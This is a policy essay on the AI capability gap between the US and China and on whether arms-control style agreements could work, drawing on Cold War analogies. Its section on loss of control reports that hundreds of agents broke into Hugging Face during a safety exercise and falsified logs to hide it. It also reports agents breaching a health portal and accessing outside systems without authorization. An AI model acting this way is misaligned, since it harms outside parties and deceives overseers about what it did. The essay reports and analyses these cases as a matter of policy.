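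Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so we can also convert a gap in points into time. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then about two weeks old, scored 154. At that rate, the difference is about eight months of progress.

The American government's estimate is similar. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI used nine sets of questions and tasks in five fields, which it chose before seeing the results, and estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5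 has about 12 times the odds. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than nine times in ten.

Other measures show almost no gap. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's annual AI Index concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed," with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which overtook leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as "all but erased."

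### Hacking ability

Skill at cyberattacks is more relevant to an agreement about dangerous models than skill at building websites. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured cyberattack skill separately since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Both are open-weight models, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run them.

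On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as an Anthropic model released almost seven months earlier. AISI's tests of open-weight models from 2025 found gaps of six to ten months, so by this measure the gap has narrowed.

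AISI warned that its result did not show whether Chinese models would match the unusually large jumps that two American models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 provided an early test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

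Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the institutes called their results preliminary because they could run only a few tests. But Kimi K3, which had supposedly erased the American lead, was clearly behind American models at attacking networks, the skill that most worries security officials.

The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, may explain the shortfall. A Chinese laboratory can collect output from the public versions of American models, but those versions have safeguards that restrict help with hacking. A laboratory that relied on distillation might come close in ordinary coding but remain well behind in cyberattacks. Moonshot may also have put more effort into the skills its customers pay for.

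### Computing power and chips

Epoch's estimates of training compute show a much larger gap. Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, released that September, with about 1.5 × 10²⁵, or one thirty-third as many. Epoch labels both estimates speculative. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used only about four times as much training compute as Qwen3-Max, so the gap depends heavily on which American model is compared. These figures exclude the computing power that companies use for experiments and serving customers.

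American policy is partly responsible for this gap. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Anthropic says the United States and its allies lead in computing power because of their innovation and these export controls. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with Chinese laboratories and wants stricter controls. But China's security minister also describes the controls as a serious restriction.

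Nvidia's H200 is currently the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under an American license, according to TechRadar, but they have ordered few. Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. If it is that far behind, China is giving up computing power now so that it will depend less on the United States later.

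The chip gap has not produced an equally large gap between models. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch's index and Qwen3-Max 145, despite the difference in computation. Anthropic, quoted in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028*, attributes this to loopholes in the export controls and to large-scale distillation. Chinese researchers may also have become better at using scarce chips. If Anthropic is right, Washington could widen its lead by closing the loopholes and would have less need for an agreement. If better use of chips is the reason, stricter controls would do less, and China would probably remain a few months behind.

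Because of the difference in computing power, an equal compute cap would also restrict the United States more than China. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would have forbidden Grok 4 but allowed Alibaba to train a model more than six times larger than Qwen3-Max. It would have restricted the United States immediately, but China only if it later wanted to train models above the cap. Under START I, by contrast, both sides had to make cuts because both had already built more warheads than the treaty permitted.

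### Why the estimates disagree

| What the estimate compares | Date | Who made or reported it | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, many tests combined | 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| General capability, including unpublished tests | April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| General capability, on tests DeepSeek chose | April 2026 | CAISI | About 2 months |
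| Best model from each country | March 2026 | Business Today, on Stanford's AI Index | 2.7% in score |
| Cyberattack skills of open-weight models | July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Step 17 against step 28.5 |
| Training compute, Qwen3-Max against two American models | 2025 | Epoch AI | About 4 to 33 times less |

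The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own report suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 96% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 44% and 78% on programming tasks that CAISI had never published. Developers can prepare for a public test, and its questions can end up in the training data. An easy test also hides differences. On one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 100%, so the test could barely measure how much better GPT-5.5 might be.

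The estimates in months also depend on how the analyst counts. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose an American company releases models that score 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese company releases one that scores 145 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind counting from the weaker American model and three months behind counting from the stronger one. The writer prefers to draw a smooth line through the American scores, which passes 145 in April and makes the gap six months.

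Even one organization's figures can imply different gaps. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points is almost seven months. The two estimates probably differ because American companies made large improvements in quick succession. An open-weight model could then match the best closed models from four months earlier and still be far behind the newest one.

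Every estimate of capability also relies on models that outsiders can test, but a laboratory in either country may have a better model that it has not released.

The best estimate of the overall gap is seven or eight months, because Epoch and CAISI each used many tests and reached that figure separately. China is therefore close enough for its restraint to be worth something. If it held back for a year, it would get models as capable as today's best American ones several months later than it otherwise would.

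### What China has said about limits

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing development of the most advanced models so that safety work could catch up. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers and, eventually, international cooperation. But he also wanted the United States to keep its lead and to tighten its controls on exports to China.

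China's foreign ministry rejected the Anthropic CEO's call for an AI slowdown, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI (NDTV Profit, *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*). The state-backed Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook." That same weekend, a journal under China's internet regulator published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. According to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian-language report based on The Washington Post, Chen accused unnamed countries of using national security as a pretext to keep others from advanced technology. He wrote that the Biden and Trump administrations had both restricted Chinese AI through chip sanctions.

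China regulates AI strictly at home, and Chen has warned that misuse of the technology could threaten political stability and critical infrastructure. But Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report drawing partly on Bloomberg, describes Chinese leaders as treating domestic safety rules and international competition separately. They are still unwilling to accept outside limits on AI development.

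Xi prefers to talk about access. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he said AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump called the United States the world leader in the technology and said the country opposed "anything to control or stifle SI."

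The United States government has not offered China an equal limit, so China has not rejected one. Amodei's plan would slow the leading American laboratories while the United States continued to deny China the chips it needs to catch up. A Chinese official could reasonably see the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. In any serious negotiation over a compute cap, China would probably ask for relief from the export controls, as the Soviet Union kept asking for limits on American missile defense during the START talks.

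### How a lead changes the calculation

A simple condition shows what an American president would have to weigh. The United States should accept an agreement if

(r₀ − r₁) × L > V + c × H.

Here r₀ is the chance, without an agreement, of a catastrophe that would harm both countries, and r₁ is the chance with an agreement. L is the loss to the United States if the catastrophe happens. V is the value of the lead the United States would give up, c is the chance that China cheats without being caught, and H is the harm to the United States if it does.

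The table applies the condition to a small lead of six months and a large one of three years. All the numbers are invented, and scaled so that the catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000.

| | Small lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lead given up (V) | 5 | 25 |
| Chance of undetected cheating (c) | 30% | 30% |
| Harm from undetected cheating (H) | 40 | 10 |
| Expected harm from cheating (c × H) | 12 | 3 |
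| Total cost of the agreement | 17 | 28 |
| Benefit if the risk falls by 2 percentage points | 20, so accept | 20, so refuse |
| Benefit if the risk falls by 5 percentage points | 50, so accept | 50, so accept |

The larger its lead, the more the United States gives up by accepting restraint. A larger lead also lowers the harm from cheating, because a cheater that starts three years behind needs a long time to overtake. With these numbers the first effect is stronger, so the agreement has to reduce the risk by more than 2.8 percentage points to be worth accepting with a large lead, compared with more than 1.7 points with a small one.

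Inspections matter more when the American lead is small. If the chance of undetected cheating rises from 30% to 50%, the total loss from an agreement rises from 17 to 25 with a small lead, and a two-point fall in risk no longer justifies the agreement. With a large lead, the loss rises only from 28 to 30. Even if better inspections reduced the chance to 10%, the loss with a large lead would be 26, and the United States would still refuse. A government with a large lead may therefore emphasize verification when its real objection is to what it would lose even with good inspections.

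The United States could also lose its head start over a cheater. If Chinese intelligence stole the parameters of the best American model, China could begin a secret program at the American level.

A strong enough belief in the danger outweighs both effects, as the last row shows. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that fears of this kind led governments to accept International Atomic Energy Agency inspections that they might otherwise have found too costly or intrusive. He assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would fear it about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. His argument depends heavily on that assumption, which leaves open whether the American and Chinese governments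 share such a fear.

The table overstates the value of agreements made when the United States has a large lead. Both columns use the same reduction in risk, but a rival three years behind adds little to the danger in the near term. The United States could slow down for a year by itself and still be two years ahead. An agreement would be worth the trouble only if it did more for the United States than slowing down alone.

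V also depends on the terms. The United States would keep almost all of its lead if it agreed to give notice of incidents. A halt that let China continue until its models were as good as the American ones would end the US lead in models. If each country instead had to stop where it was, the United States would keep its lead, but China would have little reason to sign. The Defense Department ran into the same problem when it sought to be allowed more missile-defense sites than the Soviet Union.

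### Multiple warheads

SALT I did not limit missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which can send each warhead to a different target. The United States led in this technology: in 1970 it was about to deploy such missiles, and the Soviet Union had not yet flight-tested one.

In April 1970, the Senate voted 72–6 for a resolution urging the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend MIRV deployment. At the SALT talks that month, each side proposed a ban that favored itself. The Americans, who had already done much of their testing, offered to ban flight tests and deployment, with on-site inspection. A test ban would have kept the Soviet Union from developing the technology. Soviet negotiators offered to ban production and deployment but allow tests, so that their engineers could catch up. Neither side accepted the other's offer.

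The Soviet Union caught up four years later and could make better use of the technology on land because its missiles were larger. The Minuteman III carried three warheads, while the main version of the Soviet SS-18 carried ten. The 308 SS-18s alone could deliver about 3,000 warheads, or three for each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos. By the late 1970s, American officials feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. They spent years arguing about where to put a new missile so that it would survive. Henry Kissinger said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

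The acceptance condition can mislead in the same way if V covers only the years in which the lead lasts. Suppose a new weapon is worth 5 a year to the leader while no one else has it, and the rival matches it after four years. The leader gains 20. If the rival's version then harms the leader by 3 a year for 15 years, the leader loses 45. A government that looked only at the first four years would keep the weapon out of the agreement and end up with a net loss of 25.

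The American mistake on MIRVs was less clear than it looks in hindsight. Satellites could not have checked a ban on deployment, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors. A ban on flight tests would have been easier to check from a distance, but Soviet leaders had good reason to reject a ban that took effect after most of the American tests and before their own. American submarines also remained safe from a first strike, so the United States could retaliate even if it lost its silos. The MIRV case shows that Washington undervalued a limit, though Moscow might not have agreed to one.

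An AI lead of seven or eight months is much shorter than the four-year lead in MIRVs. If AI methods spread as quickly as they have since 2023, the United States would have a new capability to itself for less time. China might also use some capabilities more effectively, as the Soviet Union did with MIRVs. For example, the Stanford report puts China ahead in robots (Caixin Global, 2026), so better AI for controlling machines could be worth more to China even if an American company developed it first.

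### Would the lead last?

The MIRV comparison would fail if an early lead in AI became permanent. AI systems already help with AI research, so the country with the best models might improve them faster and widen its lead. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on verifying AI agreements, argues that a lead large enough to bring a lasting advantage removes the leader's reason to accept even monitoring, because warning the rival would only weaken that advantage. V in the condition above would then be so large that only an extreme fear of catastrophe could outweigh it.

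Daley thinks an exchange of warnings is plausible if both countries expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the drawbacks of an emergency race to catch up outweigh the benefit of secrecy. A declaration agreement could then help both, since each would have less reason to fear a surprise.

The record since 2023 fits the second situation better. The United States has had more computing power and the best models throughout, yet Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of the American ones, and usually much closer. On AISI's cyber tests, the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Kimi K3's results are a reason for caution because they suggest China had not matched the American jump of April 2026. The past three years may also be a poor guide if AI begins to speed up research much more than it does now.

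Lissner (2021), in *The Future of Strategic Arms Control*, argues for acting early because states can limit a new military technology before they deploy it, while they are still unsure who will gain from it. Lonergan expects the same uncertainty to make states hesitate. Lissner's argument is stronger when both governments think they could lose than when one is confident of winning.

A lead of months gives the United States another reason to bargain early. It can offer China access to better chips, and that offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve. But Chinese leaders may prefer to wait if they expect to catch up in a few years, because terms agreed now would reflect the American lead.

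American officials don't seem to think that waiting will weaken their position. Bessent describes Chinese chipmakers as many years behind and wants American laboratories to keep their advantage. Their confidence resembles Carlucci's about sea-launched cruise missiles in 1988. The measurements support that confidence about chips, but much less about AI models.

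## Do both governments fear a harm that neither can prevent alone?

A government gains most from a rival's restraint when it cannot protect itself alone. During the Cold War, neither Washington nor Moscow could protect its cities from the other's nuclear weapons, and leaders on both sides knew it. Researchers and officials have suggested four dangers that might give governments a similar reason to limit AI. People could lose control of an AI system, terrorists or criminals could misuse one, rivals could sabotage each other's AI projects, or military AI could start a war by accident. Any of these dangers would motivate limits the way nuclear vulnerability did only if it threatened both countries, leaders in both recognized it, and neither country could remove it alone.

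### Nuclear vulnerability

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon follows Schelling in arguing that the size of nuclear explosions matters less than a state's ability to destroy an enemy's population without first defeating its army. The United States has thousands more warheads and a much larger economy than North Korea, but it cannot safely invade.

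This protection requires that some weapons survive a surprise attack. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, its chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. More warheads would help it against silos, whose positions it knows, but would not help it find a submarine. It also cannot rehearse the whole attack, so its leaders would never know whether the 99% estimate was right. Missile defense would also have to be nearly perfect, because a system that stopped 95% of 200 warheads would still let ten through.

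Both governments could see this danger for themselves. They had watched their own nuclear tests, and satellites showed them many of each other's launchers. An American president did not have to trust a Soviet leader's warnings or a scientist's forecast to know that a war could destroy American cities.

### Would advanced AI end that vulnerability?

Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that if only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could quickly develop new missile defenses and cyberweapons and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

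Fearon thinks this very unlikely, even for AI far beyond human ability. The leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defense. The rival could respond to better sensors with decoys and random movements, and to better hacking by disconnecting its nuclear command systems from outside networks. It could get around missile defenses, for example by smuggling small bombs into the country. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because it worried about American missile defense.

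Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI system that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed for a while, and that the victim's countermeasures could create new dangers. His argument is therefore weakest on timing, since a rival might need years to hide its weapons better. But the country ahead in AI would also need time to build factories, train crews and produce thousands of working parts before it could field AI-designed weapons.

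If Fearon is right, a country that loses the AI race will still have its nuclear deterrent, so neither government needs a limit on AI to avoid conquest. That removes one of the main arguments for an agreement. But in the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might attack anyway.

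### Loss of control

Fearon's argument concerns what one state could do to another with AI. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that become a threat in their own right. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. People would have minimal oversight of the process and might be unable to control the result.

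A superintelligent system that escaped human control would endanger everyone, including its developer's allies, so both governments would share the danger. This danger is much harder to see than a nuclear arsenal. Governments can test a bomb, but they cannot safely test whether humanity would lose control of a superintelligent system, so leaders have to rely on experts, who disagree.

In 2026, several incidents gave leaders a more concrete harm to fear. In July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They also falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal used for Medicare, the country's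 public health insurance. Anthropic has also disclosed cases in which its agents accessed outside systems without authorization.

These incidents show that agents can exceed their instructions in ways that harm outsiders, but not that people would be unable to stop a more capable system. A government could also conclude that its own companies need stronger containment, which it can require without anyone else's agreement.

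The American lead makes that response more attractive. If American models are seven or eight months ahead, a dangerous system will probably appear first in an American laboratory, where Washington has authority. But regulating American laboratories would only delay the danger if Chinese developers later built the same system. A government that believes in the risk of losing control of AI therefore cannot expect to prevent it alone in the long run.

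### Misuse by third parties

Leaders already know about terrorism and computer crime, so they need less persuasion that individuals or small groups could misuse AI. Fearon considers such misuse the more serious security problem. He writes that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. A small group may not share the concerns that give governments reason to hold back, such as fear of retaliation and the difficulty of protecting their own people from the disease.

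Both governments face this danger, and neither can deal with all of it alone. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies. Washington can forbid an American company to publish a dangerous model but cannot stop a Chinese company from doing so, and Beijing has the same problem with American companies. Fearon compares this to nuclear proliferation, which the superpowers came to see as a common threat. He expects AI to be harder to control, because scientists would gain a lot from wide access and monitors would struggle to identify forbidden work.

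Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC in November that any AI-based attack comes from foreign models, which he called predominantly Chinese, and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead (quoted in Frudd, 2026, Epoch Times). The Hugging Face break-in contradicts his claim about foreign models, unless he meant only deliberate attacks. More important, someone who expects better American models to stop the attacks believes the United States can protect itself alone, and so has less reason to negotiate.

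Even a shared fear of terrorists might not lead the two countries to limit their own best models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the superpowers free to build more weapons. The United States and China could similarly agree to restrict who gets access to dangerous models while continuing to develop them.

### Sabotage of AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (now Meta's chief AI officer) (2025) propose a form of vulnerability specific to AI. They expect a state to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to bring overwhelming power. If China thought that an American project was close to achieving this, it could secretly corrupt the training, attack the data centers through their networks or, as a last resort, bomb them. The United States could do the same to China. Each government would then have a reason not to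 seek such power. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War term for the certainty of nuclear retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that the vulnerability exists today. The largest data centers are hard to hide or put underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and rivals could interrupt the supply of chips. But a government could reduce all these weaknesses over time, so they want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. The ABM Treaty also limited defenses to keep both sides vulnerable. But missile defenses of the time could not have stopped a full attack even without the treaty, while a well-protected AI project might survive sabotage.

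Too little vulnerability could also be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, ballistic missile attacks would be the only threat left. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt the projects. No one has shown that laboratories could hold security at that level as both attackers and defenders improve.

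Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They point out that a government can recognize a nuclear attack and usually knows who launched it, whereas AI progress is gradual and parts of it may be invisible, so a rival would not know when to act. Sabotage might also fail or provoke a war. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which could deter China from attempting sabotage.

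Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, so it does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. They also suggest fully automated AI research as a red line, and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to respond. Their reply is convincing on retaliation but weaker on the red line, because laboratories are automating research gradually. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favors stopping the development of superintelligence, also finds the argument circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a government would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

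Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise another objection. A state loses its project whether it stops under threat or continues and is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 1,000 to a state, the attempt costs 20, and sabotage succeeds 90% of the time. Continuing is still worth 0.1 × 1,000 − 20 = 80, while stopping is worth 0. To make stopping the better choice, the rival must threaten something besides the AI project, imposing a further loss of more than 80 / 0.9, or about 89, whenever sabotage succeeds.

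MIRI reaches a similar conclusion from evidence that sabotage has limited effects. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese players repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that slowing a rival and making it spend money on protection would still be useful. That would be less useful than a threat that deters both sides from trying.

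MAIM therefore describes a vulnerability that both countries share for now but that either may be able to reduce alone. MAIM also depends on leaders believing that preventing a rival's superintelligence is worth risking a war. If they accepted Fearon's argument that their nuclear deterrent would survive, they would have much less reason to take that risk.

### Accidental escalation

Leaders do not have to believe in superintelligence to fear this danger, because it already involves nuclear weapons. Both militaries want AI to analyze intelligence and recommend actions. In the War on the Rocks essay, Lonergan warns that faulty AI analysis could lead a government to think an attack was coming. Lonergan writes that in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war over an intelligence report that AI had produced and that was false. Some language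 models, including one from DeepSeek, have also leaned toward nuclear options in simulated crises.

Pressure to act quickly would make such errors harder to catch. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He fears commanders on either side could come to depend on a machine's recommendations in wartime. He also said nobody has worked out enough concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war.

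Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars start because leaders decide to fight them, not by accident. But leaders can base that decision on false information, and AI could supply more of it. Each country can keep people in charge of its own weapons but cannot ensure that the other does. Accidental escalation is therefore the closest of the four harms to the Cold War condition. It is a reason to agree on rules for military use and a way to communicate in a crisis, but it gives little reason to limit the training of commercial models.

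### What leaders say they fear

American officials have often described falling behind as the greater danger. In June 2026, the month before the break-in at Hugging Face, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was that China would get ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

By September, Bessent was also talking about uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. He said before the summit that American and Chinese officials had discussed both, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. The July incident may help explain the channel for reporting incidents, but it cannot explain the AI dialogue, which Trump and Xi had agreed to start in May. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorized access to websites or other online resources would be a likely reason to use the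 channel.

Trump showed less concern. He said before the summit that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is," and claimed that China agreed (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). In his speech of 10 November, Bessent spoke of shared risks and of preventing misunderstandings, but also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

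Later that month, VOA reports, Trump told the Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good," though it had "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it." According to Frudd, he then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd also reports that Trump summed up the competition at the White House as "whoever wins SI wins."

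Trump was therefore more open to regulation in November than in September, but he still treated the danger as a minor drawback in a technology race the United States had to win. Bessent went further and named specific risks, but even he told CNBC that "we must stay ahead." The incidents seem to have added a subject to the talks without changing the American priority of staying ahead.

Chinese leaders talk more consistently about control. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI development to remain "always under human control." In Shenzhen he urged Trump to help prevent security risks from AI, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could cause miscalculation and escalate conflicts. But Lonergan notes that Beijing also worries that AI threatens Communist Party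 rule, a fear Washington does not share. China's government also dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as fearmongering, so its calls for control do not mean it thinks development should slow.

Some American politicians are more alarmed. In late November Wang published an essay saying it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, shared the essay and called for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Neither Trump nor Bessent has said anything close to that.

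### A shock that both sides share

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to a war that could have destroyed both countries at once. Both leaders understood the danger without needing an expert to explain it. Both had helped create the crisis, and neither could end it safely without the other's cooperation.

The 2026 incidents, by contrast, involved American agents and, at Hugging Face and in Australia, targets outside China, so a Chinese official could see them as a failure of American companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described to VOA an accident in which an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down a hospital. That would be closer to the Cuban crisis if the laboratory were in one country and the hospital in the other, but the harm would still be far smaller than the one the American and Soviet governments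 feared in 1962. The false intelligence report of spring 2026 resembles the Cuban crisis more, since it could have led to war between the United States and China, but neither Trump nor Xi has publicly treated it as a turning point.

The Cuban missile crisis also had a limited effect on arms control. The two governments set up a hotline within a year, but Cameron attributes the test ban more to Soviet fears about West Germany, and limits on long-range missiles took a decade. An equally frightening AI accident might first lead to better communication, and to limits on development only much later or not at all.

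### Is the belief strong enough?

| Agreement | What a government would have to believe | Have American leaders said so? | Have Chinese leaders said so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | The other side could mistake an AI accident for an attack | Yes, broadly | Yes, broadly |
| Declaration agreement | Being surprised by the rival's models is worse than revealing one's own plans | No | No |
| Compute cap | Very large training runs endanger the country that carries them out | No | No |
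| Halt | Continued development could cause a catastrophe that outweighs any lead | No | No |

Both governments' existing beliefs are enough to justify an agreement to notify each other of AI incidents. Such notices would help with accidents and some misuse, and neither government would have to accept a forecast about superintelligence. The remaining obstacles are practical, such as getting companies to report incidents.

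A declaration agreement is harder to justify given what the two governments now believe. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods suggests that he wants fewer surprises, but he has not said that he would reveal American training runs to achieve that. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the two countries could agree to, given their relationship. A serious accident in either country could change that, especially if officials could not tell which model had caused it.

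To accept a compute cap, leaders would have to fear their own laboratories' next models as well as their rival's. That fear would have to be large enough to meet the acceptance condition, because an agreement cannot remove more risk than a government thinks exists. In the earlier example with a small American lead, the agreement had to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.7 percentage points. A president who put the chance at 1% would refuse even if the agreement removed the danger entirely. Trump has not given a number, but his phrase "almost completely good" suggests a low one.

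A halt would require an even stronger belief, since the United States would give up more. Ansari and some researchers appear to hold it. Nothing Trump or Xi has said in public suggests that either fears AI the way Kennedy reportedly feared nuclear war over Cuba.

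## What could inspectors count?

Two governments that fear the same danger still each need to know whether the other is keeping its promises. In nuclear arms control, governments usually checked by counting weapons. An AI model is a computer file that its owner can copy quickly and satellites can't see. But a company needs tens of thousands of specialized chips to train a leading model, and it keeps them in large buildings that use as much electricity as a town. The most detailed plans for verifying an AI agreement therefore start by counting chips.

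### Missiles in silos

Even missiles were once hard to count. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares failed talks in 1964 between the United States and the Soviet Union on a ballistic missile freeze with the SALT talks that began five years later. By 1964, American satellites had found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch facilities for its spacecraft and its missiles, so a photograph of a rocket on its pad did not show whether it would carry a spacecraft or a warhead. The United States asked to inspect both missile and space facilities, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks ended.

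By the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union had moved their missiles into underground silos at separate military sites, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood above ground at well-known launch centers. So in 1971 American intelligence analysts could easily tell the Soviet missile force from the space program. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and SALT I capped missile launchers, relying only on satellites to check compliance.

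Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to the change in the rockets than to better satellites, because the analysts of 1971 relied on physical differences in the rockets and their launch sites. They accept that the approach of nuclear parity also made limits more attractive, but parity may deserve more weight than they give it. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have preserved its lead, and Soviet leaders had reason to refuse even without the dispute over inspections. Silos made it possible to check SALT I, but other changes helped make both sides want it.

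Analysts used the satellites to count silos rather than the missiles inside them. A silo takes a long time to build, cannot move and holds one missile, so counting silos was a good substitute for counting missiles. The silo count became a worse measure of nuclear strength once each missile carried several warheads. Counting chips is a similar substitute for measuring AI capability, and it becomes less accurate as better training methods produce more capability from the same number of chips.

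### How START I and New START counted

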